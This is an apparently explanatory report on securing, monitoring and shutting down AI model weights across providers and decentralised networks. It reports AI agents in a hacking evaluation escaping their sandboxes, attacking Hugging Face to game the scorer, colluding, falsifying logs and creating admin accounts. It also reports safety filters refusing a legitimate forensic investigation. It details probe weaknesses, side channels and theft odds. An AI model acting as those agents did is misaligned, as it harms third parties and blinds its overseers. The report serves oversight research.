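Suppose a provider stores the encrypted one-terabyte model and the developer keeps the key. The provider can't run the model, and under Sun and colleagues' definition the file alone isn't a model, because nobody can read the weights from it. But the provider lacks only the 32-byte key, which is too small for an egress limit to block. Someone with one shard from the 64-chip example would still need about 984 gigabytes of weights.

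Encrypted copies of the weights still need protection from theft. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief could keep an encrypted file until the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption. Changing the key later wouldn't protect the stolen file, because the old key would still open it.

Encryption makes the weights easier to delete. If the developer destroys every copy of the key, all the files encrypted with it become useless at once, including any the developer has forgotten or can't reach. Destroying the key doesn't affect unencrypted copies or enclaves that have already loaded the weights.

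While the provider's chips run the model, the provider has a complete set of usable weights in its building but isn't supposed to be able to read them. It can still turn the model off, because NVIDIA's protection doesn't prevent anyone from cutting the power. The chips lose their temporary keys when they reset, which leaves the provider with the encrypted file, and the developer then controls whether the model can start again.

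This division of control makes developers more willing to place weights on other organisations' machines. IT-Online reports that Google offers its Gemini models on customers' premises with Blackwell's confidential computing. SpaceXAI has a similar arrangement with Dell. Placing weights at more sites conflicts with RAND's advice to keep them on few systems. Each new site stores another encrypted copy and, while the model runs, gives more people physical access to hardware that contains the decrypted weights.

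## Models that no participant holds in full

Every arrangement so far has a developer who decides where the weights go and can gather them in one place. In an open training network, strangers train a model together over the internet, contributing chips and joining or leaving as they like. Some of these networks give every participant a copy of the whole model, while others give each participant only one pipeline stage, which is a few consecutive layers.

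### Whole replicas and single stages

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest run with whole replicas. The company Covenant AI trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, with an average of 16.9 contributing to each update. They used a relative of DiLoCo, training alone for 30 steps, or about 20 minutes, and then exchanging heavily compressed changes to the weights for 70 seconds. Each participant needed at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips to hold and train the whole model. Secrecy didn't matter, because Covenant AI released the weights publicly. The model scores about as well as Llama 2 70B, an older model from Meta. In the newsletter *ImportAI 449*, Clark (2026) calls it a bit old-fashioned for 2026.

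*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports on a run in which each node held a single stage of the model. The company Pluralis Research organised the run from 14 May to 23 June 2026. The model, Pluralis-8B, has 8.6 billion weights split into seven stages. Outside contributors ran 330 nodes over the 40 days, about 60 at a time, mostly with consumer graphics cards. A card with 24 gigabytes of memory was enough to join. According to Pluralis Research's *What is Agora?*, a shorter test with Pluralis-13B followed in September.

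Avraham and colleagues write that in their system "no single party ever possesses the full weights". This was true of the contributors but not of Pluralis, which had the full weights throughout the run. It ran at least four nodes in every stage, kept the first and last stages to itself, and saved checkpoints of every stage to cloud storage every 500 steps. A contributor who passed through all five other stages would still have lacked 12 of the model's 32 layers.

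### Collecting a model piece by piece

Keeping two stages back requires an operator, and Pluralis wants its networks to run without one eventually. Strangers would then hold every stage, and a thief could collect them all by joining, copying a stage, leaving, and rejoining under another name until the network had assigned the thief every stage. Rejoining was common in Pluralis's run, which admitted 208 clients, counted by internet address, and readmitted 106 of them later.

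The stolen pieces would fit together even if the thief had copied them months apart, because the weights of a finished model don't change. But during training, old copies go out of date, especially early on.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Pluralis Research, gives mainly economic reasons for preventing any participant from obtaining the whole model. Training a large model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and a network could repay its contributors by charging for answers. But a participant who had the whole model could run it independently and keep the income, which would leave little reason to contribute chips.

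### Changing the weights but not the answers

Shards form a complete set only if they fit one another. The method in *Unextractable Protocol Models* keeps changing the weights so that only shards from about the same time fit. At regular intervals, each pair of neighbouring stages goes through these steps:

1. The earlier stage generates a random matrix M and its inverse, M⁻¹.
2. It multiplies its last matrix, V, by M, which changes the activations it sends.
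3. The later stage multiplies its first matrix, U, by M⁻¹, which cancels the change.
4. Both stages discard M and M⁻¹.

The model's answers stay the same because VMM⁻¹U = VU. For example, suppose the earlier stage sends the activations (3, 1), and the later stage multiplies them by the weights (2, 5) and adds the results to get 11. If M is a quarter turn, the activations become (−1, 3) and the weights become (−5, 2), but the sum is still 11.

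| Pieces | Activations | Weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from before the transform | (3, 1) | (2, 5) | 6 + 5 = 11 |
| Both from after the transform | (−1, 3) | (−5, 2) | 5 + 6 = 11 |
| Earlier stage from before, later stage from after | (3, 1) | (−5, 2) | −15 + 2 = −13 |

Real transforms are random rotations and reflections of vectors with thousands of numbers. In the paper's main example, the network adds a new transform every 30 seconds on top of the earlier ones. To match two pieces, a thief needs the product of all the transforms between them. But a participant sees the transforms at its own stage while it takes part, so it could match pieces that are one step apart. The network therefore makes newcomers wait two steps.

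The structure of language models strengthens the protection. Each layer adds its results to the vector it received, so the original vector also passes through each stage. Every stage therefore needs a matrix that converts this vector from the form used at the stage's entrance to the form used at its exit. This matrix depends on the transforms at both ends, so a thief has to collect all the stages at almost the same time. In a network whose layers replace the vector instead, the thief could collect one pair of neighbouring stages at a time.

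### The odds of collecting every stage

Long and colleagues estimate the thief's chances from four numbers:

- p is the share of all available nodes that the thief controls.
- R is the number of replicas of each stage.
- S is the number of stages.
- T is the number of time steps during which the thief takes part. A new step begins with each transform.

They assume that the network fills every place at random at each step. Without the transforms, the chance of collecting every stage is approximately

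(pRT)^S

Here pR is roughly the chance of getting a particular stage in one step. Multiplying by T gives the chance over all the steps, and the thief has to succeed for all S stages. With the transforms, the thief has to get every stage within three consecutive steps, and T steps contain T − 2 such periods. The chance is then approximately

(T − 2)(3pR)^S

Suppose p is 0.001, R is 10 and S is 32. Over ten steps, the first formula gives 0.1³², or 10⁻³², and the second gives 8 × 0.03³², or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴⁸. Both chances are negligible, but they differ greatly over longer periods:

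| Steps | Time, at 30 seconds per step | Chance without transforms | Chance with transforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 minutes | 4 in 10 million | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁷ |
| 500 | 4 hours | 81% | 9 × 10⁻⁴⁷ |
| 1,000 | 8 hours | 99.9% | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 1,000,000 | 347 days | Almost 100% | 2 × 10⁻⁴³ |

The column without transforms uses the paper's full expression, [1 − (1 − p)^(RT)]^S, because the short formula works only when pRT is well below 1. At 100 steps, pRT equals 1, and the short formula would wrongly give the theft a probability of 1. The formula with transforms works only when 3pR is below about 0.2, and here it is 0.03.

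A real thief would also be slower than this, because networks don't reassign every node every 30 seconds. Clients that got into the Pluralis-8B run typically waited almost six hours.

### What a large coalition could do

Long and colleagues assume that most participants are honest and that any attacker has far fewer nodes than the network needs. An honest majority alone is not nearly enough. The table applies their full formula to the same network over 10,000 steps, about three and a half days.

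| Share of nodes the attackers control | Chance of a complete, matching set |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 10⁻⁴⁵ |
| 1% | About 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 5% | 99% |
| 10% | Almost 100% |

Long and colleagues suggest leaving each node in its stage, which would stop attackers from constantly trying new combinations. A coalition would then have to cover every stage at once. If the network assigned nodes at random, a coalition holding about 100 of the 320 places in this example would have a roughly even chance of covering all 32 stages. With 100 replicas of each stage instead of ten, it would need about 120 of 3,200 places for the same chance. The number needed hardly grows with the network, so the share needed falls from about a third to less than 4 percent.

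The transforms do not protect against such a coalition, because the coalition's shards all come from the same step. A large network would therefore need a way to detect whether 120 apparently separate participants are really one company, which is difficult if anyone can join.

### Tests on small models

Long and colleagues tested the method on two open models, Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion weights and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. With 32-bit weights, both models predicted text as well after 10,000 transforms as they had before. Rounding errors built up when the weights had only 16 bits, and eventually made the models unusable. Each node therefore has to keep a more precise copy of its weights on disk, apply the transforms to that copy and load a rounded version onto its chip.

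For the Llama model, a transform every 30 seconds added about 3 percent to response times, 0.1 percent to network traffic and 10 percent to memory use. Long and colleagues report that one transform takes 0.05 seconds, less than 0.2 percent of 30 seconds, so the 3 percent probably includes a separate transform for each of the model's 16 layers. All the tests simulated the network on a single machine, so real delays could differ.

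The method also worked in training, where it took 1.6 percent more time and hardly affected the results for three sizes of GPT-2, an older model. But it needs an optimizer whose stored data can be transformed along with the weights. Adam's can't be, because Adam squares the gradients, which removes the plus and minus signs that the conversion needs. Pluralis-8B used a variant of Adam, so the published method would not have worked for it.

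To test whether a thief could repair mismatched pieces, Long and colleagues combined layers of the Llama model from different steps. The combination predicted text about as badly as random weights. They then retrained it until its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token, fell to 20, about the same as the original model's. This took at least 60 percent of the tokens needed to train a new model to that level, and reaching a perplexity of 17 took about 80 percent. Long and colleagues think even 10 percent of the cost of training a large model would probably be too much for most attackers.

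There are several reasons to doubt that repair would always be this expensive:

- The comparison is with a short training run. A new model needed 20 billion tokens to reach a perplexity of 17, while Covenant-72B trained on 55 times as many. A thief might save a larger share of a long run.
- Every layer was a separate stage, so there were mismatches throughout the model. A 32-layer model in seven stages would have only six. Long and colleagues mention testing a few mismatches, but publish the repair costs only for many.
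- They retrained the combined model in the ordinary way. A method designed to find the missing transforms might be cheaper. Brown and colleagues cheaply undid a similar disguise in a single layer.

The transforms also leak if the same text passes through the network at two different times, because a thief can compare the two sets of activations and work out what changed. Long and colleagues consider this impractical because a thief is very unlikely to see the same input twice. They discuss participants who send false activations, which the network could detect, but not a participant who is also a customer and can send the same prompt again. A network that sells answers would need to keep participants from handling their own prompts.

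### Secret sharing and encrypted computation

Cryptography offers stronger ways to hide the weights. In secret sharing, each participant gets a random-looking number for every weight, and the weight can be recovered only by combining the numbers. For example, two participants could share the weight 7 as 52 and 55, which add up to 107, or 7 if counting restarts at 0 after 99. Neither participant can learn anything about the weight from its own number, whereas a participant with a pipeline stage can read all the weights in it.

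The participants can calculate with their shares. To multiply the weight by 3, each multiplies its own number by 3. One gets 56 and the other 65, which add up to 121, or 21 without the hundreds digit. But if the activations are secret too, the participants have to exchange messages each time they multiply a weight by an activation, and again for steps such as replacing negative numbers with zero. A language model needs these operations in every layer, and a message over the internet often takes tens of milliseconds. Two participants would also need at least two terabytes between them to share the one-terabyte model, because each stores a number for every weight.

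Encrypted computation would let participants run the model on weights they can't read. Long and colleagues reject both approaches because they require "prohibitive" computation or communication, though they don't measure how much. Their own method adds little overhead because it protects only the combination of the stages. Its security depends on how many stages an attacker can get at once and how much work repair takes, with no mathematical guarantee for either.

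### The No-Off problem

If no participant holds the whole model, no participant can withdraw it alone. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, calls this the "No-Off Problem" and considers it the most significant long-term risk of such networks. A company can cut the power to its own datacenter, but a network keeps running as long as the remaining nodes can support the model. To stop it, participants would have to leave at about the same time, even though they earn money by staying, and newcomers would have to decline to replace them. Long adds that a model capable of influencing people could keep recruiting participants.

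Running a model and stealing it both require at least one replica of every stage, so any set of nodes that can keep the model running is also enough to steal it. Adding replicas therefore makes the model harder to shut down but also easier to steal. In the example with 32 stages and ten replicas of each, shutting down a random half of the nodes simultaneously would have only a 3 percent chance of removing every replica of some stage, which would stop the model. Shutting down 70 percent would have a 60 percent chance, and shutting down 90 percent would almost certainly succeed.

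If a shutdown did remove a whole stage, the model might be lost permanently. Nobody would have a full backup, and stages that participants saved at different times wouldn't fit together. Openly released weights, such as those of Covenant-72B, are even harder to withdraw.

Long describes a possible emergency measure in which outsiders join a dangerous training run and send wrong gradients until they ruin the model. This could work if the network checks only some contributions and punishes cheating by taking a deposit, because a government could afford to lose many deposits. If better protection against sabotage let the network check every contribution with little computation, this measure would no longer work, and the only option left might be to physically disrupt the communication networks. Wrong gradients also can't affect a model that has finished training.

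Existing networks still depend on particular people and companies. Pluralis could have stopped its run by turning off its own machines, because nobody else had the first and last stages. But Pluralis Research's *Overview* describes a future in which training would slow but continue if a government suddenly revoked contracts for cloud chips. It also lists protection against hostile participants as future work.

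A network can also depend on whoever controls the payments. Covenant AI trained its model through Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards people for contributing computing power. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026 and accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping control of the network. According to Unchained, Covenant's founder alleged that Steeves had suspended the payments that were the team's income. If the allegation is true, one person could put a supposedly decentralised project under severe financial pressure. Cutting off payments could remove participants' main reason to keep running a model, even though it would not delete the model.

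### The case for and against

Long argues that these networks would reduce the risks of AI overall, despite the No-Off problem. His main concern is that a few companies will control the most capable models. If schools everywhere relied on AI tutors built on the same few models, for example, those companies could influence what students believe. Smaller countries would have to use models developed under other governments' rules. A network would let them contribute computing power and have a say in how the model develops.

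He thinks openly released models don't solve this problem, because they depend on companies giving away something very expensive. Pluralis Research makes a similar argument in a blog post and adds that outsiders can't see the training data of leading open models or help develop the next version.

Long also expects incentives to attract far more computing power than any company has. He estimates that Bitcoin mining used an average of 17 gigawatts in 2022, compared with 0.24 gigawatts for the 350,000 NVIDIA H100 chips Meta planned to have by the end of 2024. The comparison shows that payments can attract a lot of hardware, but not that the hardware could train a leading model, because Bitcoin miners can work almost independently while chips that train a model have to exchange large amounts of data. Covenant-72B, the largest run so far, combined about 20 participants at a time.

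Long points out that anyone can remove the safeguards from openly released weights, whereas changing a network's model would require many participants to agree. This is a safety advantage if the weights can't be stolen. But participants who earn money from the model may vote for changes that make it more profitable and less safe.

He also argues that a network would be more transparent than a company because its training data and methods would be public. Outsiders could then see how participants trained the model, but would still need to examine the finished weights for hidden problems. Long and colleagues acknowledge in *Unextractable Protocol Models* that their method prevents people from inspecting or disabling the weights, and warn that it could help someone run a harmful service "without fear of takedown or forensic analysis".

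One proposal is for a diverse group of participants to monitor the model and enforce rules for its use, with public records that outsiders can check. Outsiders could also test the model by sending it prompts. But monitoring its activations would need cooperation from the participants who run the relevant stages, and stopping the model would need enough participants to give up their income at the same time.

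## Monitoring and stopping a model that runs in many places

A developer that runs its own model can monitor it or switch it off without asking a network of strangers to agree. But it still has to keep track of many machines, often in several companies' datacenters. The developer can monitor the model in four main places.

| Place | What a monitor sees there | What it misses | Who must cooperate if another company runs the machines |
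|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Prompts and answers | Internal jobs that bypass the gateway; requests at other providers | The provider, which operates the gateway |
| Activations at one layer | Patterns in the model's calculations | Patterns nobody trained the monitor to find; other running copies | The provider, which has to run the developer's monitor beside the weights |
| Logs | Past requests, commands and connections | Activity on other companies' machines; anything an intruder has falsified | Every provider, and sometimes the victims |
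| Traffic between groups of chips | How much data moves, when and where | The content, if encrypted, and all work inside a group | The datacenter's operator |

### Reading prompts and answers

One monitor at a gateway covers every replica behind it, but each provider has its own gateway. If someone splits a suspicious job between Amazon's and Google's services, each company sees only part of it.

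The text can also be ambiguous. After a break-in, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, tried to analyse the attacker's commands with commercial AI models. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines instead (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

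Checking all the text with a second AI model can double the cost of a service if the second model is as capable as the first, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). In 2025, Anthropic estimated that using the small Claude 3.5 Haiku to check the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25 percent to the cost.

### Reading activations

Monitoring with an activation probe takes much less computation. The probe is a small classifier applied to the vectors the model has already computed at one layer, often near the middle. The simplest kind multiplies each number in a token's vector by a learned weight and adds up the results to score the token. It then averages the scores over the whole text and raises an alarm if the average is above a threshold.

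Google uses probes in its public Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones. One possible reason is that averaging scores across all tokens hides a short harmful request in a long prompt. Suppose the ten tokens of a harmful request score 5 each and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 20 tokens, the average is 2. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens that contains the same request, the average is −0.94, and the probe misses it. One of their new designs looks for the highest-scoring tokens, so the harmless text around them doesn't lower the score.

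The best probes made about as few errors as Gemini 2.5 Flash did as a monitor, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Some monitors combined the two, with a probe deciding the clear cases and Flash deciding only the uncertain ones. One such combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. However, these methods did little against attackers who adapted their prompts to get past the monitor, and the study covered only prompts, not answers.

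Anthropic also combines probes with separate classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a probe and a separate classifier make more independent errors than two separate classifiers do, so each is more likely to catch what the other misses. *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*, a summary from the United Nations University, gives figures for the complete system. The probe flags about 5.5 percent of exchanges for a closer look. The system adds a fortieth as much computation as its predecessor did and wrongly flags 0.05 percent of real traffic, down from 0.38 percent. At the new rate, a service with 100 million exchanges per day would still have 50,000 false alarms daily.

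Copying the activations takes almost no time. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) measured a slowdown of 0.067 percent on a 7-billion-weight model handling eight requests at once, not counting the probe's own calculations. Setting the threshold is harder. The researchers used harmless examples to choose thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 10 percent. This worked on two sets of tasks, but the false-alarm rate on a third was 18.7 percent. They set no threshold for a fourth set because it had only 23 harmless examples. Even if none of those had triggered an alarm, the true rate could have been as high as 12 percent.

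When a model is divided among machines, every running copy needs its own probe on a chip that computes the layer the probe reads. If one group of machines processes the prompt and another generates the answer, a probe in the first group can't read the answer's activations. A service that reuses cached keys and values doesn't recompute the activations of earlier messages, so the probe has to save its earlier scores or it will score only the newest message.

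If the model runs inside a hardware enclave, the probe has to run there too, as part of the approved program. Probes would be even harder to use in a network that keeps rotating its activations to prevent theft, as Pluralis Research has proposed. A probe would stop working after the first rotation unless the participants rotated it too.

### Telling training from serving

Inspectors who check an international agreement to slow AI development might not be allowed to read users' text or the model's activations. They could still measure traffic, because training usually moves far more data between groups of chips than answering questions does. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a proposal from August 2026, relies on this difference. Inspectors wouldn't need to recognise training from its traffic pattern, because the network would make large training runs too slow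 to be worthwhile. The design has four parts:

1. The operator groups chips into pods that are just large enough to run the largest existing models. One pod might be a rack of 72 NVIDIA chips.
2. A device limits each pod's outside traffic to one gigabit per second in each direction.
3. A router sends every request to a random pod, and pods can't contact one another directly.
4. Cameras, locked enclosures and spot checks protect the equipment.

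Lucid Computing estimates that a pod can read at most 450,000 tokens per second, or 1.8 megabytes of text. Even with many images, the pod would receive no more than about 60 megabytes per second. The cap allows 125 megabytes per second, so it should hardly affect an honest operator.

Suppose the largest existing model has 6 trillion weights and a cheater wants to train one with 60 trillion. The weights and other training data would take up about 480 terabytes, enough to fill the chip memory of 36 pods. The cheater could put different pipeline stages in different pods, but each pod would have to send its activations to the pod with the next stage. With 100 pods and random routing, only one attempt in 100 would reach the right pod. Lucid Computing estimates that training would take at least 350 times as long as without the restrictions.

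That figure comes from an analysis by Claude, an AI model, and Lucid Computing has not yet built the system or let anyone try to defeat it. The penalty also depends on the cap, and a cap of ten gigabits per second would reduce it to 35. Pod size may matter as much as the cap. Decoupled DiLoCo needed only 0.84 gigabits per second in the simulation of eight datacenters, which would fit under the cap if each pod could hold the whole model. Lucid Computing acknowledges that the guarantee is weaker for smaller models and for new training methods.

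Reinforcement learning on an existing model could be especially hard to rule out. The pods would only have to produce attempts, which look like ordinary answers, while a trainer somewhere else updated the weights. An update of 20.3 gibibytes, the average in Fireworks AI's example, would take about three minutes to transfer over a pod's connection, although the operator would also need a way to load it.

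The restrictions would also change how companies serve models. Moonshot AI's remote prefill cluster sends 13 gigabits per second of key-value cache, far above the cap for a single pod, so prefill and decode would probably have to share a pod. Web searches and other tools would have to run outside the pods, and developers couldn't fine-tune or debug models inside them. The main alternative is for inspectors to record the traffic and repeat some of the calculations. This could give a stronger guarantee, but the inspectors' machines would need the weights.

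### Hidden channels

Neither method works if the operator can send data out without using the monitored cables. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) considers a state that owns a datacenter and hides transmitters in its servers. Data could leave by radio, sound, power lines or cooling pipes. The paper suggests metal enclosures, jamming, sensors and surprise inspections. These measures only need to limit hidden signals to a few kilobits per second.

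The maximum rate of such a channel follows from the Shannon–Hartley theorem:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the rate in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band, and S/N is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. A band one gigahertz wide can carry one gigabit per second when signal and noise are equally strong. If shielding and jamming make the signal about 1.5 million times weaker than the noise, the limit falls to roughly one kilobit per second.

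MIRI calculates that at 5 kilobits per second, a model with 70 billion weights at one byte each would take over three years to copy. The one-terabyte model would take about 50 years. Compressing the smaller model to 1.15 bits per weight would cut the time needed to steal it to about six months, but the compression would damage the copy and might make it useless.

MIRI puts the cost of materials below 1 percent of the cluster's price. The estimate comes from a three-week research project, and nobody has tested the complete defence. MIRI expects the inspectors to have the advantage because a state trying to cheat in secret fails if they catch it once. If 1 percent of servers contained hidden transmitters, checking 300 at random would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, provided the inspectors always recognised a transmitter when they saw one. MIRI isn't sure they would, even after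 taking the hardware apart.

A channel of 5 kilobits per second can carry 54 megabytes per day, which is very little for stealing weights but plenty for an AI agent that only needs to send commands.

### Weights inside, actions outside

In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked another company during an internal test. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI was measuring the models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, and had switched off some of the usual safeguards. The models worked as agents, meaning they could run commands as well as write text. Their commands ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct internet access.

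Agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR and a researcher from Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. About 700 of them joined the attack.

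The agents didn't need to copy their weights to act on other machines. A model can stay on its inference servers while the software around it carries out its commands elsewhere, and those commands are far too small to trigger a limit designed to stop weight theft. Conversely, a perfect sandbox would have contained the agents but wouldn't have stopped a thief from copying a checkpoint out of storage.

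The surrounding software also affects what a model tries to do, so the weights alone don't determine how dangerous a running copy is. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in later tests, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they used ChatGPT's standard instructions and software.

OpenAI's accounts describe no theft of weights. The blog post *…but have the weights left the server?* argues that OpenAI should have to show that none took place, though its author thinks a theft unlikely. This demand seems reasonable, because on 19 July agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters and reached stored cloud credentials. An intruder with such access may be able to reach the weights.

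Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, is more worried about copies that stay inside an AI company. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she gives her personal view that agents will probably be able to keep a hidden deployment running there by early 2027. Because the deployment would use the company's own chips and weights, limits on outgoing data might never reveal it. To find it, the company would have to account for every running copy and the computing power each one uses.

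### Two companies' logs

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and reconstructed it from more than 17,000 logged events, but couldn't tell from its logs which model was behind the attack. OpenAI had the agents' records but didn't yet know about the break-in. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI got in touch as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

The companies made the connection on 20 July. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. While investigating, Hugging Face had also found one of OpenAI's server names. If several providers served a model, the evidence would probably be split in the same way, with each company holding only part of it.

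OpenAI did not fully act on earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but they decided not to stop it. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but they weren't running on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is only modest evidence that they would catch a different kind of attack, because OpenAI has studied this one closely.

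Anthropic found similar cases only when it checked its past tests after OpenAI's announcement. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that Claude models had broken into three organisations, starting as early as April.

Logs can also be wrong. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined, so the record showed a different command from the one that ran. All the cases it saw were small. OpenAI says the tampering it observed didn't affect the logs that its graders and monitors use. Both can be true only if they refer to different records or cases. Either way, a developer should keep at least one log that the agents can't write to.

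### How OpenAI stopped the model

OpenAI's response shows how long it can take to shut down a model, even one that the company never released.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 20 July | Stopped the ExploitGym runs, blocked the test, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and restricted the sandboxes' network access |
| 23 July | Had shut down all reported jobs that used the main model's family, and locked the weights |
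| 25 July | Stopped all training and inference related to the main model and the models derived from it |
| 29 July | Found and shut down another, little-used checkpoint from the same family |

On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the main model. It found the overlooked checkpoint the next day. It also moved the model family's checkpoints to restricted storage, deleted the copies in their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

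### One stage, one copy

Turning off a single machine does much less. The 512 chips in the earlier example run eight copies of the one-terabyte model, each divided into eight stages on eight servers. If the operator switches off one server, the copy it belongs to can't produce answers, because activations can't pass through the missing stage. The other seven copies keep running, and the router sends users' requests to them. To stop all eight copies this way, the operator would have to switch off at least one server in each.

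Even the broken copy can be running again quickly. A replacement server has to load only 125 gigabytes, which takes ten seconds at 100 gigabits per second. Software that replaces failed servers automatically could restart the copy before anyone noticed.

A complete shutdown therefore has several steps:

1. Block new requests at every gateway and turn off automatic restarts.
2. End every running copy, including those used for internal tests, reinforcement learning and checking answers, and stop any training runs.
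3. Cancel all credentials that agents have used or created, and remove any programs they left on other machines.
4. Withdraw the decryption keys, so that nobody can start an encrypted copy.
5. Find all checkpoints, compressed versions and models derived from the same weights, and lock or delete them.
6. Have every provider confirm that it has done the same.

Skipping the third step can let later agents regain access. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

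The developer can't carry out all these steps when other companies run the model. On Amazon Bedrock, for example, AWS would have to end the running copies of Claude and delete the files. The developer can do nothing about weights that someone has already stolen and decrypted. Networks with the No-Off problem may have nobody who can order a shutdown.

Speed also matters, because in the Hugging Face attack, agents went from running code in one part of the system to administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It is also developing a tool to stop all tests of a given type at once, and eventually wants severe alerts to trigger an automatic shutdown. If many of those alerts were false, the shutdowns would interrupt a lot of legitimate work.

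After the incident, two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" certain AI systems. A developer could slow a public service at its gateways, but it would have to end the running copies to suspend the model and deal with the stored weights to prevent a restart. OpenAI needed nine days to find the last known checkpoint of a model family under its own control. That case doesn't show how long it would take to stop a model that several companies serve to the public.

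## What export controls and AI laws treat as the model

Recent government restrictions on AI models apply to the weights, to models identified by name, to the use of a running model or to the chips that do the computing. Which of these a rule covers matters much more when a model's weights, chips and users are in different countries than when they are all in one building.

### A license for weights

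US export controls cover software and technical knowledge as well as goods. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which items need a license. In January 2025, its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* added the weights of the most advanced models to the list. Developers would have needed a license to send abroad the weights of any unpublished model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. BIS planned to refuse most applications, with an exception for companies from the United States and 18 partner countries.

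BIS chose to control weights because an adversary who has the architecture and code still can't use a model without them, and because one leaked copy could spread anywhere. The rule calls weights "parameters" and defines a parameter as "any value learned during training (e.g., network weights, biases, etc.)". It sets no minimum number and doesn't mention incomplete sets, so read literally, it covers a single shard. BIS's reasons suggest a narrower reading, since a shard alone doesn't give an adversary the model's abilities.

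The definition leaves out activations and the key-value cache, because the model doesn't learn them in training. It is less clear about the data that sites exchange during training. A gradient isn't a learned value, but the weight differences that DiLoCo sites exchange come closer to being one, because anyone with the starting weights can use them to calculate the new weights.

The limit of 10²⁶ operations applies to the whole model, whatever hardware is used, so a developer couldn't avoid it by splitting a training run between two countries. Under the rule's counting method, training a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, takes about six operations per weight per token. A dense model with a trillion weights, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and so require a license. A mixture of experts with the same number of weights might use only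 50 billion of them for each token. Training it on the same data would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, far below the limit, although the weights of each model could fill a one-terabyte file.

The BIS rule also covered fine-tuned or quantized (stored with less precision) versions of models made abroad with controlled US chips. If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data from another closed model, the developer had to add the operations used to train that other model to the new model's total. A small model trained on a larger model's answers could therefore need its own license.

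The rule imposed no new restrictions on using models through an app or an API, the interface other companies' software uses to reach a model. BIS wanted to control where the weights were while still letting the rest of the world use the models remotely.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but BIS dropped the rule two days earlier. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the rule rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, BIS had no working control on weights when it next wanted to restrict a model.

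### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to HSF Kramer, a law firm, Fable 5 is essentially Mythos 5 with added safeguards for public use. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order also applied to foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

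| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Anthropic receives the order at 5:21 pm Eastern Time and disables both models for all customers |
| 18 June | Four members of Congress ask Commerce for its legal basis and evidence |
| 23 June | Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sues the government |
| 26 June | Commerce lets selected organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the license requirement for both models |
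| 1 July | Access to Fable 5 starts to return worldwide |

The order was an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS impose a license requirement on one company immediately and without public notice. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, it covered sending the model out of the United States, moving it between or within foreign countries, and releasing it to a foreign person in the United States.

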